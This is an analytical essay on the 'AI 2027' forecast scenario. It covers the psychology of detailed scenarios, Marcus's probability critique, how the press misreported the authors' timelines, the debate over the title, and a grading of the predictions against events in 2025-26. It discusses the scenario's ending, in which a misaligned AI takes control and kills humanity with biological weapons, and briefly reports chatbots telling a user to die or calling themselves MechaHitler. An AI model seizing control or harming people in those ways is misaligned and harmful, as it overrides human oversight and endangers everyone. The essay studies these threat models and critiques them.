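Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke mistakes, and they say the results don't show how common the mistakes are in general. The wording also greatly affects how many people make them. When students were asked what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% mistakenly gave the second group the higher number. When they were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% did. Asking beforehand how many of the 100 were over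 55 reduced this to 11%.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that wording questions in terms of frequencies makes many such biases disappear. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, a commentary on the dispute, agrees that many of the mental shortcuts Kahneman and Tversky proposed as explanations have weaknesses, but is much less sympathetic to Gigerenzer's attempt to discredit their findings. Frequencies are also harder to use for AI 2027 than for a health survey, since 2027 will happen only once, so a forecaster has to ask readers to imagine 100 possible versions of it.

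People may also take "probable" to mean something like "believable". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out with a game that didn't use the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones and asked students to bet on a sequence of colours appearing somewhere in 20 rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, but the extra green makes it look more typical of a mostly green die. Of the 125 students who played for a $25 prize, 65% chose the longer sequence.

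Money and expertise don't reliably prevent this mistake, but simple changes to a question can make it much rarer.

### Does imagining an event make it seem likelier?

Readers of AI 2027 spend an hour or more picturing events, and picturing an event can be enough to change how likely it seems. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference.

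In his other experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups didn't differ in the season record they predicted.

Repetition matters too, at least for emotional events. Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*, had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew, and combined these at random. The students used each combination to imagine an encounter that might happen to them within five years. The next day they imagined half of the 90 encounters three times each, then went through all 90 once more and rated how plausible each one was, from 1 to 5:

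| Type of encounter | Imagined once that day | Imagined four times that day |
|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Pleasant | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral encounters was small enough to be due to chance. Plausibility rose most for students whose imagined encounters also became more detailed and more emotionally arousing, though a correlation among 30 people can't show that detail was the cause.

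These results fit the worry about AI 2027, since its later chapters are both detailed and frightening. But the emotional encounters seemed less plausible than the neutral ones at first, and equally plausible by the end. Repetition may therefore have removed a reluctance to believe in such events, and losing that reluctance isn't obviously a mistake.

Szpunar and Schacter also asked about plausibility rather than likelihood, because they feared that likelihood estimates would all be close to zero. In *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a paper about how people respond to climate projections, a future is plausible to the extent that people can picture it, arrange it as a narrative and accept it as something to act on. A story can be very plausible in this sense and still have almost no chance of coming true as written. Lifland told Filan on AXRP that the team wanted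 AI 2027 to be "as plausible as possible" for its level of detail.

None of these experiments used AI 2027 or any story nearly as long. They give good reason to expect that reading AI 2027 raises people's estimates of how likely its events are, but we can't tell from them by how much.

### Experts are not immune

Companies hire scenario consultants partly to make their managers less overconfident. *Mind Wide Open*, an essay on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book about political forecasting, explains that the consultants ask people to imagine a wider range of futures than usual and write a full story for each. Tetlock, who had tracked experts' predictions for 20 years, studied whether these exercises help.

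Imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, according to LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review that shares its title with Tetlock's 2005 book. The effect was stronger for experts than for educated non-specialists, and stronger for scenarios in which something changes. It was strongest in the open-minded experts Tetlock calls foxes, who usually forecast better than the hedgehogs, who see everything through one big theory.

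The experts' probabilities for incompatible futures also began to total more than 100%. A forecaster might give three such futures chances of 50%, 40% and 40%. The excess grew as the scenarios became more detailed. When someone pointed out the problem, hedgehogs tended to return to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the ones they had formed during the exercise. Limited evidence suggested that the exercises made forecasts less accurate, especially the foxes'.

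Tetlock's result is awkward for the AI Futures Project because AI 2027 is a detailed story about enormous change, written by specialists who had spent more than a year imagining it. The result also suggests a less flattering explanation for why people at Kokotajlo's exercises shortened their timelines. Writing down the fast future may have made it easier for them to believe.

Kokotajlo's remedy for false certainty is a whole tree of scenarios. Brookings (2020) gives this some support, warning in a report on the use of scenarios in planning that people are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate when they plan around a single scenario. Lifland said the team included a second ending partly because readers given only one might think the team was more confident than it was. But Tetlock's experts gave inflated estimates even when they considered several futures. More stories would probably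 help only if readers also had to divide 100% among them. AI 2027 gives no probabilities for its two endings, so readers can find both very likely without noticing the contradiction.

### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

Marcus was reminded of Linda when he read AI 2027, and he tried to put a number on how unlikely its darker ending is. He argued that the story depends on one longshot after another. They include reliable AI agents, new techniques such as neuralese, particular political choices, AIs with particular motives, and humans who give up without a fight. He supposed that there were eight such steps, gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and treated them as independent "for simplicity":

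0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹.

That is about 4 in 100 billion. Marcus concluded that he was "vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid".

He doesn't list the eight steps, and although he gives reasons to doubt several developments, none of them leads to 5% in particular. The answer depends almost entirely on that choice. To find the probability of a chain of events, a forecaster starts with the probability of the first event, multiplies it by the probability of the second *given that the first has happened*, and continues to the end. This is what happens with eight steps:

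| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Chance of all eight |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 26 billion |
| 20% | 1 in 390,000 |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |

Someone who thinks each step is more likely than not could reasonably give the whole scenario a probability of less than 1% or more than 40%. The calculation is useful for showing how quickly doubts about individual steps lower the overall probability, but it can't determine how likely each step is.

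The number of steps is also partly up to whoever does the calculation. Eight steps with an 80% chance each give a total of 17%. If a critic splits each step in two and gives every half an 80% chance, the total falls to under 3%. Each half would need about 89% to leave the total unchanged. A critic can therefore make any forecast look very unlikely by splitting steps without raising their probabilities. An enthusiast can make a forecast look too likely by combining several doubtful steps into one without lowering the probability.

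Even so, the multiplication shows a weakness of writing a forecast one period at a time. The AI Futures Project could have chosen a likely next step every time and still have written a very unlikely story. If the main events of each of the 20 chapters up to the conclusion of the race ending had an 80% chance of following from the chapter before, all 20 would come true only about 1% of the time.

Marcus also treats a delay as a failure. He writes that if one longshot arrives late, the whole timeline moves back. That is a good argument against the story's dates, but his figure of 4 in 100 billion is supposed to be the chance that AI replaces humanity within a decade. The story reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, so its events could happen several years late and still fall within that decade.

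### Steps that share a cause

The least realistic assumption in Marcus's calculation is that the events are independent, meaning that one happening doesn't change the probability of the others. If OpenBrain had a superhuman coder in March 2027, the coder would speed up the research and make a superhuman AI researcher by the end of that year much more likely. It would also give the White House more reason to get involved and China more reason to steal the model.

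A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 1 in 16 chance that AI can soon automate most of its own research. If it can, each of eight steps has an 80% chance. If it can't, none of them happens. Each step then has an overall chance of 1/16 × 80% = 5%, exactly as Marcus assumed. But the chance of all eight is

1/16 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 1%.

Once the first step has happened, we know that AI can automate research, so each of the other seven steps has an 80% chance instead of 5%. This makes the chance of all eight steps happening about 270 million times his result, although no single step, considered alone, is more likely than before.

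This example is as artificial as Marcus's, and it exaggerates in the other direction. The scenario's steps don't all share one cause, and some make others less likely. After a theft, OpenBrain tightens its security, which makes a second theft harder. A war over Taiwan could follow from a fast race and then end it by cutting off the supply of chips. A serious estimate would have to account for these connections, and neither Marcus nor the AI Futures Project published one for the whole story.

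### The exact story and its general outcome

The authors agree with Marcus that events won't unfold exactly as they wrote them. In *Forecasts vs. Fiction*, Sun asked Kokotajlo whether stacking one prediction on another creates an illusion of certainty. He called this a real worry and said that every added claim makes the story less likely, and that the probability of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. He does expect the real future to have a lot in common with the scenario.

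A tiny probability for the exact story is little evidence against that broader claim. Suppose an outcome could come about in 300 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 0.1% chance. The outcome then has a 30% chance, but a detailed story about any one of those ways will almost certainly be wrong. China could come within two months of OpenBrain without stealing Agent-2 in February, and a misaligned AI could take control without a 6–4 vote.

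Tversky and Kahneman noted that when people judge probability by imagining scenarios, they favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps over equally probable ones that could happen in many unlikely ways. Readers of AI 2027 may therefore underestimate the chance that something, such as a market crash or a court order, interrupts the story. They may also dismiss the possibility of an AI takeover because they find the one they read about unconvincing.

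The extinction in the race ending shows how vivid detail can hide a large doubt. Lifland told Filan on AXRP that he thinks it less than 50% likely that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, and that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He said such an AI would have to give up very little to keep people alive, and it might care about them slightly. These estimates make extinction roughly 50% likely even if a misaligned AI takes control, and extinction by biological weapons in 2030 must be less likely still. Few readers would guess this from the story, because it describes the killing without mentioning the doubt.

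Marcus is right to complain that nobody estimated the likelihood of the main alternatives. Pointing out that many paths lead to the same outcome doesn't fill that gap. Those paths would need to have a substantial combined probability, and a single story, however well written, can't show that they do.

### What the authors got in return for the detail

The team knowingly accepted a lower chance of being right in order to give a detailed forecast. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast in August 2026 that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work things out in detail and offer specific hypotheses, even if each one is unlikely. He now thinks the story has too few unlikely shocks, but he admitted that including more would have given critics more to attack.

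Although Tversky and Kahneman are the main source of the case against detailed scenarios, they make a similar point. They write that a prediction of 6% to 9% inflation may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right.

By that standard, some details in AI 2027 are worth much more than others. Specifying that OpenBrain is months ahead of its rivals makes the forecast more likely to be wrong, but readers learn something important from it about who could slow down. Most readers learn almost nothing from the type of military contract, which also adds a way for the forecast to be wrong.

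Detail can also make critics more specific. Alexander wanted AI 2027 to be concrete enough that people would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own version. Lunt quotes that remark at the top of his rival forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He thought the scenario was way off, and published his own predictions so that he could legitimately gloat at Christmas 2027 if he was right. *Most Questionable Details in ‘AI 2027’*, by a reader who mostly liked the story, goes through the parts that seem doubtful, including the claim that OpenBrain's algorithmic progress is 50% faster by early 2026. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* sets the timeline debate aside and questions whether the leading AI would have overwhelming power.

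These critics found different weak points, which supports the authors' argument. A vaguer warning that AI might be dangerous would have given them much less to criticize. But the authors most clearly changed their own dates in response to Peter Johnson and titotal, who examined the timelines model. They could have published that model and its code without the story. Lifland was also disappointed by how little good work other people built on the story.

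Another defence of the story doesn't depend on it being probable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that thanks Kokotajlo among others for feedback, points out that defence planners don't wait to agree on the probability of a crisis before preparing for it. They plan for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 because either would be disastrous and is plausible enough to take seriously. The report recommends treating forecasts of AGI the same way, as a range of futures to prepare for.

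That is sensible advice, but planners still need a rough idea of the odds to decide how much to spend. If Marcus's number were right, preparing for anything like the race ending would be a waste of money. If the odds were 1%, it would deserve a great deal of attention, and raising them to 3% might not change the plans much. Marcus's number depends on two assumptions he doesn't justify, so it is a poor reason to ignore the scenario, though the RAND argument is an equally poor reason to believe in it.

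The authors' defences work better for readers who check the details than for those who read the story once and come away alarmed. Lifland told Filan that a scenario has the advantage of feeling "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, but this is very close to the effect that worries psychologists. The feeling helps readers take a real risk seriously if the AI Futures Project is right about the danger, and misleads them if it is wrong.

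Tversky and Kahneman's health survey suggests that counting cases is an easy way to reduce the problem. Alexander came close to this when he called AI 2027 an "80th percentile fast scenario", but he wrote this on his own blog, and the percentile covers only the speed of events. If the story had appeared beside estimates of how many of 100 possible futures include a theft by China, a misaligned AI or human extinction, readers would have known how likely the authors thought each one was.

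## Who read it, and did they take it as a prediction for 2027?

Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, according to the AI Futures Project, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander's interview with Patel. Lifland told Filan that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations.

The authors appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast Hard Fork, on the national security site Lawfare and with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, the company that OpenBrain most resembles. On YouTube, the channel AI Explained summarised and criticised the scenario, a host called Wes went through it page by page, and the host of Doom Debates called it "quite a masterpiece". Somebody put a dancing anime girl in front of the website's panel of figures, and a San Francisco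 bar played the result at an "AGI Readiness Happy Hour".

By 2026, Rodriguez and Cox were describing AI 2027 as "read by millions", though they give no source for the number. It is plausible if it includes the Chinese coverage, which probably reached over a million people by itself. But people who visited the website didn't necessarily read the story, which takes an hour or more, and many others must know AI 2027 only from a video, a summary or a headline.

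### Bengio, Vance and the question of influence

The foreword includes a recommendation from Bengio, whom a footnote describes as the world's most-cited computer scientist. He "highly" recommends reading what he calls a "scenario-type prediction", and says that such work can help people notice important questions and see what emerging risks might do. He also warns that "nobody has a crystal ball", and says nothing in favour of 2027 as a date.

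It is less clear whether Vance read it. Marcus wrote that the Vice President "claims to have read it". The *Guardian*, as retold by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, reported only that Vance seemed to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview. When the interviewer, Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, asked him about taking a pause, Vance replied, "The honest answer to that is that I don't know," because China might not pause too.

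*SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes this exchange as proof that the scenario "failed completely" to make the White House take a pause seriously. One commenter found that uncharitable, arguing that American officials had treated every new technology as a contest with China for more than a decade, so getting a vice president not to dismiss a pause immediately was a big achievement for one piece of writing. The reply was that policymakers who have to choose between pausing and beating China will choose beating China every time.

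Both sides are reading a lot into a few sentences. We can't know whether AI 2027 influenced Vance without knowing his earlier views on pausing. There doesn't seem to be a documented case of a government or an AI company deciding differently because of the scenario.

The evidence is a little better for individuals. Lifland told Filan that people are now getting into AI safety because of AI 2027, and that they probably understand the threat more clearly than people who come to the field for other reasons. This is his impression and no count supports it, but he is well placed to notice. The scenario has also reached people outside AI safety. SHRM, an American association for human resources managers, lists it as a "foresight tool" for planning.

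### Where the authors said that 2027 wasn't their median

Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed on the day of publication that the scenario was faster than their median forecast. In the document's first footnote, attached to the "best guess" sentence in the foreword, they wrote that their median date for AGI was "somewhat longer than what this scenario depicts" and that the story shows "something like our mode".

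However, the footnote gives no years. "Somewhat longer" covered both Kokotajlo's median of 2028 and Lifland's of 2031. The footnote refers readers to the timelines forecast for details, but as a commenter pointed out under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, that paper gives the medians of Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote it. Readers who wanted the median of Kokotajlo, the lead author, had to find it in his posts elsewhere or on Astral Codex Ten, where Alexander answered "Sort of no" to his own question of whether the team really thought things would move this fast.

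Newspaper readers had even less chance of learning that Kokotajlo's most likely year differed from his median. In Kevin Roose's launch-week column for the *New York Times*, reprinted in The Star, Kokotajlo predicts AIs that are "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Kokotajlo later recalled telling Roose that 2027 was his mode and no longer his median, but the column doesn't mention this. Roose does write that Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect such AI in "the next two to three years", which would include 2028. Six weeks after the launch, the *Times* published Douthat's conversation with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

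On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". In it, the authors say they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 was their most likely year at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat longer. They also link to their latest forecasts. The note dealt with one critic's earlier complaint that the site had no banner to warn readers that the authors' views had changed. The critic had also complained that the domain name still had the old year in it.

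### Doomsday postponed

At the end of December 2025 the team published a new model with later dates, which the press reported in January as a reprieve for humanity. *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), an article in the business magazine *Inc*, makes the clearest mistake. Its first sentence says that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the story, superintelligence doesn't arrive until December 2027, and humanity dies in only one of the two endings, in 2030.

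The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The trade site eWeek called Kokotajlo a "Leading AI Doomsayer" (*How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, 2026). The *Daily Mirror* offered to reveal "exactly how long is left".

The AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors, which it attributed to five publications:

| Publication | Implied that the team had been confident of 2027 | Compared the old mode with a new median | Presented results from Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view |
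|---|---|---|---|
| *The Guardian* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Daily Mirror* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *The Independent* | | Yes | Yes |
| *The Washington Post* | | Yes | Yes |
| *Inc* | Yes | | |

The project was, if anything, too lenient with *Inc*, which also appears to attribute Lifland's results to Kokotajlo. The article gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's new date for superintelligence, but that date seems to come from the project's website, which at the time showed results based on Lifland's inputs by default. A label beside the graphs identified the inputs as Lifland's, but he told Filan that journalists attributed the figures to Kokotajlo anyway because Kokotajlo is better known. The site now shows Kokotajlo's results by default.

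The 2027 in the title was a mode and the 2034 in the news was a median, so a reader who compared them would think Kokotajlo had postponed everything by seven years. His median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, to the end of 2030.

Some articles did contain the correct information. The Independent quotes Kokotajlo as saying the team's timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". According to Antena 3, the *Guardian* reported that 2027 was a "most likely" estimate and that other team members expected later dates. But many people saw only the top of the *Guardian* story. The Irish Examiner reprinted it as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and readers without a subscription see only the headline and two paragraphs, in which Kokotajlo has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

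Antena 3 also reports that the new forecast no longer includes a date for the destruction of humanity, but the earlier forecasts never had one. The story gives such a date, while the research forecasts published with it stopped at superintelligence.

The journalists made real errors, and the team made it easy to do so. The team admits that its old medians and new modes weren't very prominent. It had also given the press a year, an extinction and a former OpenAI employee to put in headlines. A probability distribution for the arrival of AGI would have been much harder to misreport, but it would hardly have made the news. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, the team estimates that events have gone about 70–90% as fast as in the story, which is also difficult to fit into a headline about doomsday.

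### Was the title fair?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than 20 years, disliked the title *AI 2027* from the start. In December 2025, in the discussion of his post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that choosing it meant "pretending to be a prophet" and sacrificing credibility "come 2027" for some short-term gains. He hadn't complained earlier because he expected no one to listen.

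Kokotajlo was fairly confident that the team would have listened if Yudkowsky had objected to the title. They had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project, and Kokotajlo recalled that he himself had argued for "What Superintelligence Looks Like" for a while. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence was a possible error. Kokotajlo then looked up the team's naming survey and found that his first choice had been "What 2027 Looks Like", after his successful 2021 scenario. His second was "Crunchtime 2027", and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" was third, though he now thinks it was the only one of the three that would have been better than "AI 2027". The web address proposed for that title, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year.

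Others doubted that the third choice would have been better. One commenter counted about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence looks like, in a scenario mostly about how and when it arrives. Another thought the alternatives would have attracted less attention, and that the title did more good than harm if readers understood the dangers and found the sequence of events believable.

Another defence was that the year in the title won't matter much. If AI is clearly more than a normal technology by the end of 2027, nobody will criticise the authors for the title, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This is persuasive about experts, who will judge the authors on the general direction of events, but less so about people who know only the title. To them, AGI in 2029 would look like a failed prediction, even though it would be close to what Kokotajlo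 expected.

One reader felt that something was wrong but had trouble saying what. The reader thought the title seemed to feed hype, or that the whole piece might be "pumping in narrativium without adding enough info". (Narrativium is Terry Pratchett's joke name for an element that makes events follow the shape of a story.) The same reader said the real disagreement might just be about timelines. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation that built the website, answered that people who believe AI is coming that soon should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can correct them if it doesn't happen or treat the problem with the right urgency if it does.

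Habryka's argument justifies publishing a date, but it is strongest when the authors believe the date. By April 2025, none of the medians they gave for AGI was in 2027. A member of the team wrote in the same discussion that AI 2027 was "obviously not a confident prediction of AGI in 2027". This was clear to people who had read the footnotes, but others felt misled. One person asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario had honestly reflected his opinions when he published it. He replied that the draft dated from December 2024, when his median was still 2027.

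In the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, which discusses titotal's critique of AI 2027, one person had already objected that a harsh title can damage a project's reputation among people who never read the argument. Another commenter called this an "isolated demand for rigor", arguing that AI 2027 had also been seeking status.

One reader urged Kokotajlo to rename the scenario prominently, to something like "If AI was 2027", because many people will remember only the title. Kokotajlo shared the worry, but thought renaming had big drawbacks and would only repeat what the team had said from the start. He preferred to write another scenario, set around Lifland's later median, so that the first would not be the only one. The title stayed, and Lifland told Filan in August 2026 that it had made people focus on timelines more than the team anticipated. He still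 thinks this was good on balance, because many of them came to believe that AGI could arrive soon, which was roughly the team's message.

### Forecast, science fiction or thriller?

Readers also disagreed about what kind of text AI 2027 was. Roose's description of it as "rigorously researched science fiction" was less dismissive than it sounds. He wasn't convinced that superhuman coders would pick up the other skills needed for general intelligence, but he thought this kind of forecasting was worth doing. In the same column, Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said he had reviewed the report and it didn't seem to be "grounded in scientific evidence".

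Marcus called AI 2027 "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and suggested that Netflix buy the rights. He compared it to Michael Crichton's novels because it reads like a thriller but has the interactive graphs and citations of a research paper. He did find the timelines forecast thoughtful, but wrote that it supports the idea that superhuman coding *could* come in 2027, not that it will.

A commenter on LessWrong reported that most people outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to learn that the story in AI 2027 didn't come out of the models in its supplements. The panel of figures probably encourages readers to think it did, because the panel looks like the output of a simulation. The panel also makes the page fun to use, and people put it in their memes.

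In *The AI 2027 Scenario*, Steven Novella (2026), a neurologist who writes about science and pseudoscience, called AI 2027 "a sci-fi worst-case scenario" and unlikely, but thought each of its basic elements was plausible. The timeline, which other critics attacked most, seemed to him a small matter. "Add 20 years to the scenario," he wrote. "Does that make you feel much better?" He understood the danger without caring about the date, which is close to what Lifland hoped for. He also thought AI 2027 was not necessarily meant as a hard prediction. SHRM goes further and says that AI 2027 offers scenarios "rather than offering a single prediction".

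These readings treat the scenario as less of a prediction than it was, while *Inc* made it sound firmer than it was. The authors were trying to predict what would happen, not to describe the worst case. The format encourages both mistakes because the dates lead some readers to see a prophecy, and the characters and two endings lead others to see a thought experiment. Readers need some familiarity with forecasting to recognize the scenario as a single guess from a wide distribution of possible outcomes.

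Forecasters and technical readers mostly had that familiarity, and they treated the scenario as a list of claims to dispute. Lunt responded with dated predictions, including that the market for AI companions would at least double and that "none of the sci-fi Hollywood stuff" would come true. The host of AI Explained thought the authors had underestimated how much the public would worry about AIs that can hack by themselves. In reply, the AI Futures Project stood by its forecast that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. It pointed out that even climate change had scored only 1%.

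Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, calculated that American tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI datacenter by 15–17% or more. The AI 2027 project replied that the computing power behind the largest models grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, it grows by 17% in about six weeks.

Steve Newman, a software engineer, questioned the speed of the takeoff in his essay *AI 2027 Is A Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. Amdahl's law says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole job can go. The takeoff forecast fits roughly a century of human research into about a year. If 5% of that research had to continue at human speed, that part alone would take five years. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the work, so no part would stay at human speed.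 He thought the real limit might be computing power for experiments, and guessed that much better research taste could make the same chips more than 100 times as useful. Newman's objection is weaker than it first looks for the later milestones, but Greenblatt's answer depends on a guess that nobody can yet test.

Some sceptics bet money against the scenario. Diego Basch bet the team $100 at even odds that there would be no superhuman coder by the end of 2028, a year after the date in the title. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would turn out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, as judged in April 2028. The team member who announced Kulveit's bet on the project's blog joked that they were "basically giving money away to Jan". Kulveit wins $100 if he is right and pays $800 if he is wrong, so the team gains on average if AI 2027 has more than a one-in-nine chance of being at least as accurate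 as the older scenario.

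## How has the story compared with events so far?

On 12 February 2026, ten months after AI 2027 was published, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checks both the numbers and the descriptions in the two chapters set in that year.

For each number they estimated a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the story and 0.5 means half as fast. They grouped 15 predictions into categories, averaged the categories and got a pace of roughly 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. They rejected direct averaging because seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they consider a less direct measure of progress than what AIs can do. Their choice changed the result a lot, but it made the story look worse, so they can hardly be accused of picking a flattering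 average.

At 65% of the story's pace, the 33 months from publication to superintelligence would become about 51 (33 ÷ 0.65), which leads to mid-2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that events were keeping pace with most of the scenario's descriptions. In the chapter on mid-2025, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito, but few people use them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent that July, its announcement showed the agent booking a trip on Expedia, and the product did struggle to find users. Coding agents became more independent, as predicted, but people didn't send them much work through Slack or Teams. The scenario was most clearly wrong about OpenBrain's lead, since the real companies were much closer together. A few descriptions were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that the account of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true in April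 2025.

### One test score, three possible marks

The worst surprise among the test scores was SWE-bench Verified, the test of fixing real software problems. The best score at publication was about 72%, and a footnote in AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The authors counted 74.5%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as the best actual result. The simplest way to turn this into a pace is to divide the real gain by the predicted one:

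(74.5 − 72) ÷ (85 − 72) = 2.5 ÷ 13 ≈ 0.19.

An outside review from autumn 2025, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was much more favorable. It listed the same model at 80% in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 82% at the end of September. For these higher scores, the model could make several attempts at each problem and submit the best one.

| Score that counts | Points gained | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| 74.5%, one attempt, by August | 2.5 | 0.19 |
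| 80%, several attempts, by August | 8 | 0.62 |
| 82%, several attempts, by late September | 10 | 0.64, allowing for the extra month |

The footnote doesn't specify how many attempts are allowed, so both readings are defensible. The authors chose the stricter one. The same review found that AIs had comfortably exceeded the level the story forecast for August on basic computer tasks, but about a month late.

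METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical timelines-model run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve that the team had shared at launch.

### What the authors could and couldn't mark

Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction and how they resolved it, so anyone can redo the calculations. They still decided which sentences to grade and how to group them, and they had to guess some of the actual values.

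A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes wrong. Even then, grading it can be difficult. In the story, no incident in 2025 is as extreme as those of 2023–24, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself MechaHitler, which seems to refute this prediction, but a footnote excludes cases in which users encouraged the behaviour, as they partly had with Grok. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* left the question open.

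The AI Futures Project gave its lowest mark, 17%, to the story's prediction of how much AI would speed up AI research, which matters more to the plot than any test score. The blog Second Thoughts took this to mean that the speedup was only 17% as large as predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the main problem was their starting point. The AI Futures Project told another reader that its estimate for early 2025 was too high because the story was written before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

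In a hypothetical case, the story's speedup rises from 1.3 to 1.5 while the real one rises from 1.1 to 1.33. The real rise is slightly larger, but someone who measures from the story's starting point will find that the real speedup is only 15% of the way from 1.3 to 1.5.

The explanation is fair, but the prediction was still wrong. AI 2027's writers estimate that AI was helping researchers at the end of 2025 about as much as they had originally thought it was helping that April. The whole plot depends on how much AI helps researchers, and by that estimate it was most of a year behind the story.

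In July 2026 the team added a note saying that newer data put the pace at more like 75%. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gave a range of 70–90%. This update dropped the team's oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the poor SWE-bench result no longer counted. That change may account for some of the improvement. The team called the story's chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", "very on-point" and thought the next one, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss.

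### Late 2026 in the story and in the world

The story's revenue predictions have held up well. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month times 12) was about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion for OpenBrain. By the spring of 2026, Second Thoughts put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion, and Kokotajlo wrote that revenue had overtaken the story. It's less clear which prediction to use for 2026. The website's panel gives OpenBrain $35 billion for the year, the Manifold prediction market *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?* quotes $45 billion, and the authors' grading post gives an annualised $55 billion by the end of the year.

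Company valuations lagged behind the story at first and then caught up. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, a level the fictional OpenBrain had reached that June. *AI 2027* values the leading company at $2.5 trillion at the end of 2026. Anthropic went public on 19 November, and the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day. By 4 December, according to *Fortune*, the shares were about 45% above their offer price, which makes the company worth about $2.2 trillion.

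Spending on datacentres is also close to the forecast. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted $400 billion for 2025. Tom's Hardware put the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft that year at about $410 billion, and *Fortune* reported in October that the same four planned up to $740 billion for 2026. Not all of that is for AI, and other companies spend too, so the match isn't exact. The panel's figure of $1 trillion for 2026 is harder to check, because it covers the cost of all the AI chips then in use rather than one year's spending.

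The biggest doubt about computing power is how much has been used to train any single model. In the story, OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 took 10²⁷ operations to train, about 50 times as many as GPT-4. In February 2026 the authors' best guess was that no company had yet done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's a year earlier, though they were very unsure.

The main text of the late-2026 chapter is mostly about society, and it describes turmoil in the job market for junior programmers. The best evidence of this from the autumn is indirect. *Business Standard* reported in October that undergraduate enrolment in American computing courses had fallen by more than 12% in a year, and press coverage linked the decline to AI and the loss of entry-level jobs. Students are clearly worried about those jobs, but enrolment figures don't measure how many have been lost.

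The chapter also describes a protest against AI in Washington with 10,000 people. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, listed a protest for 19 November, but it was at Anthropic, and the issue gave no attendance figure. The chapter's prediction that the stock market will rise 30% covers the full year, so it can't be checked until 31 December.

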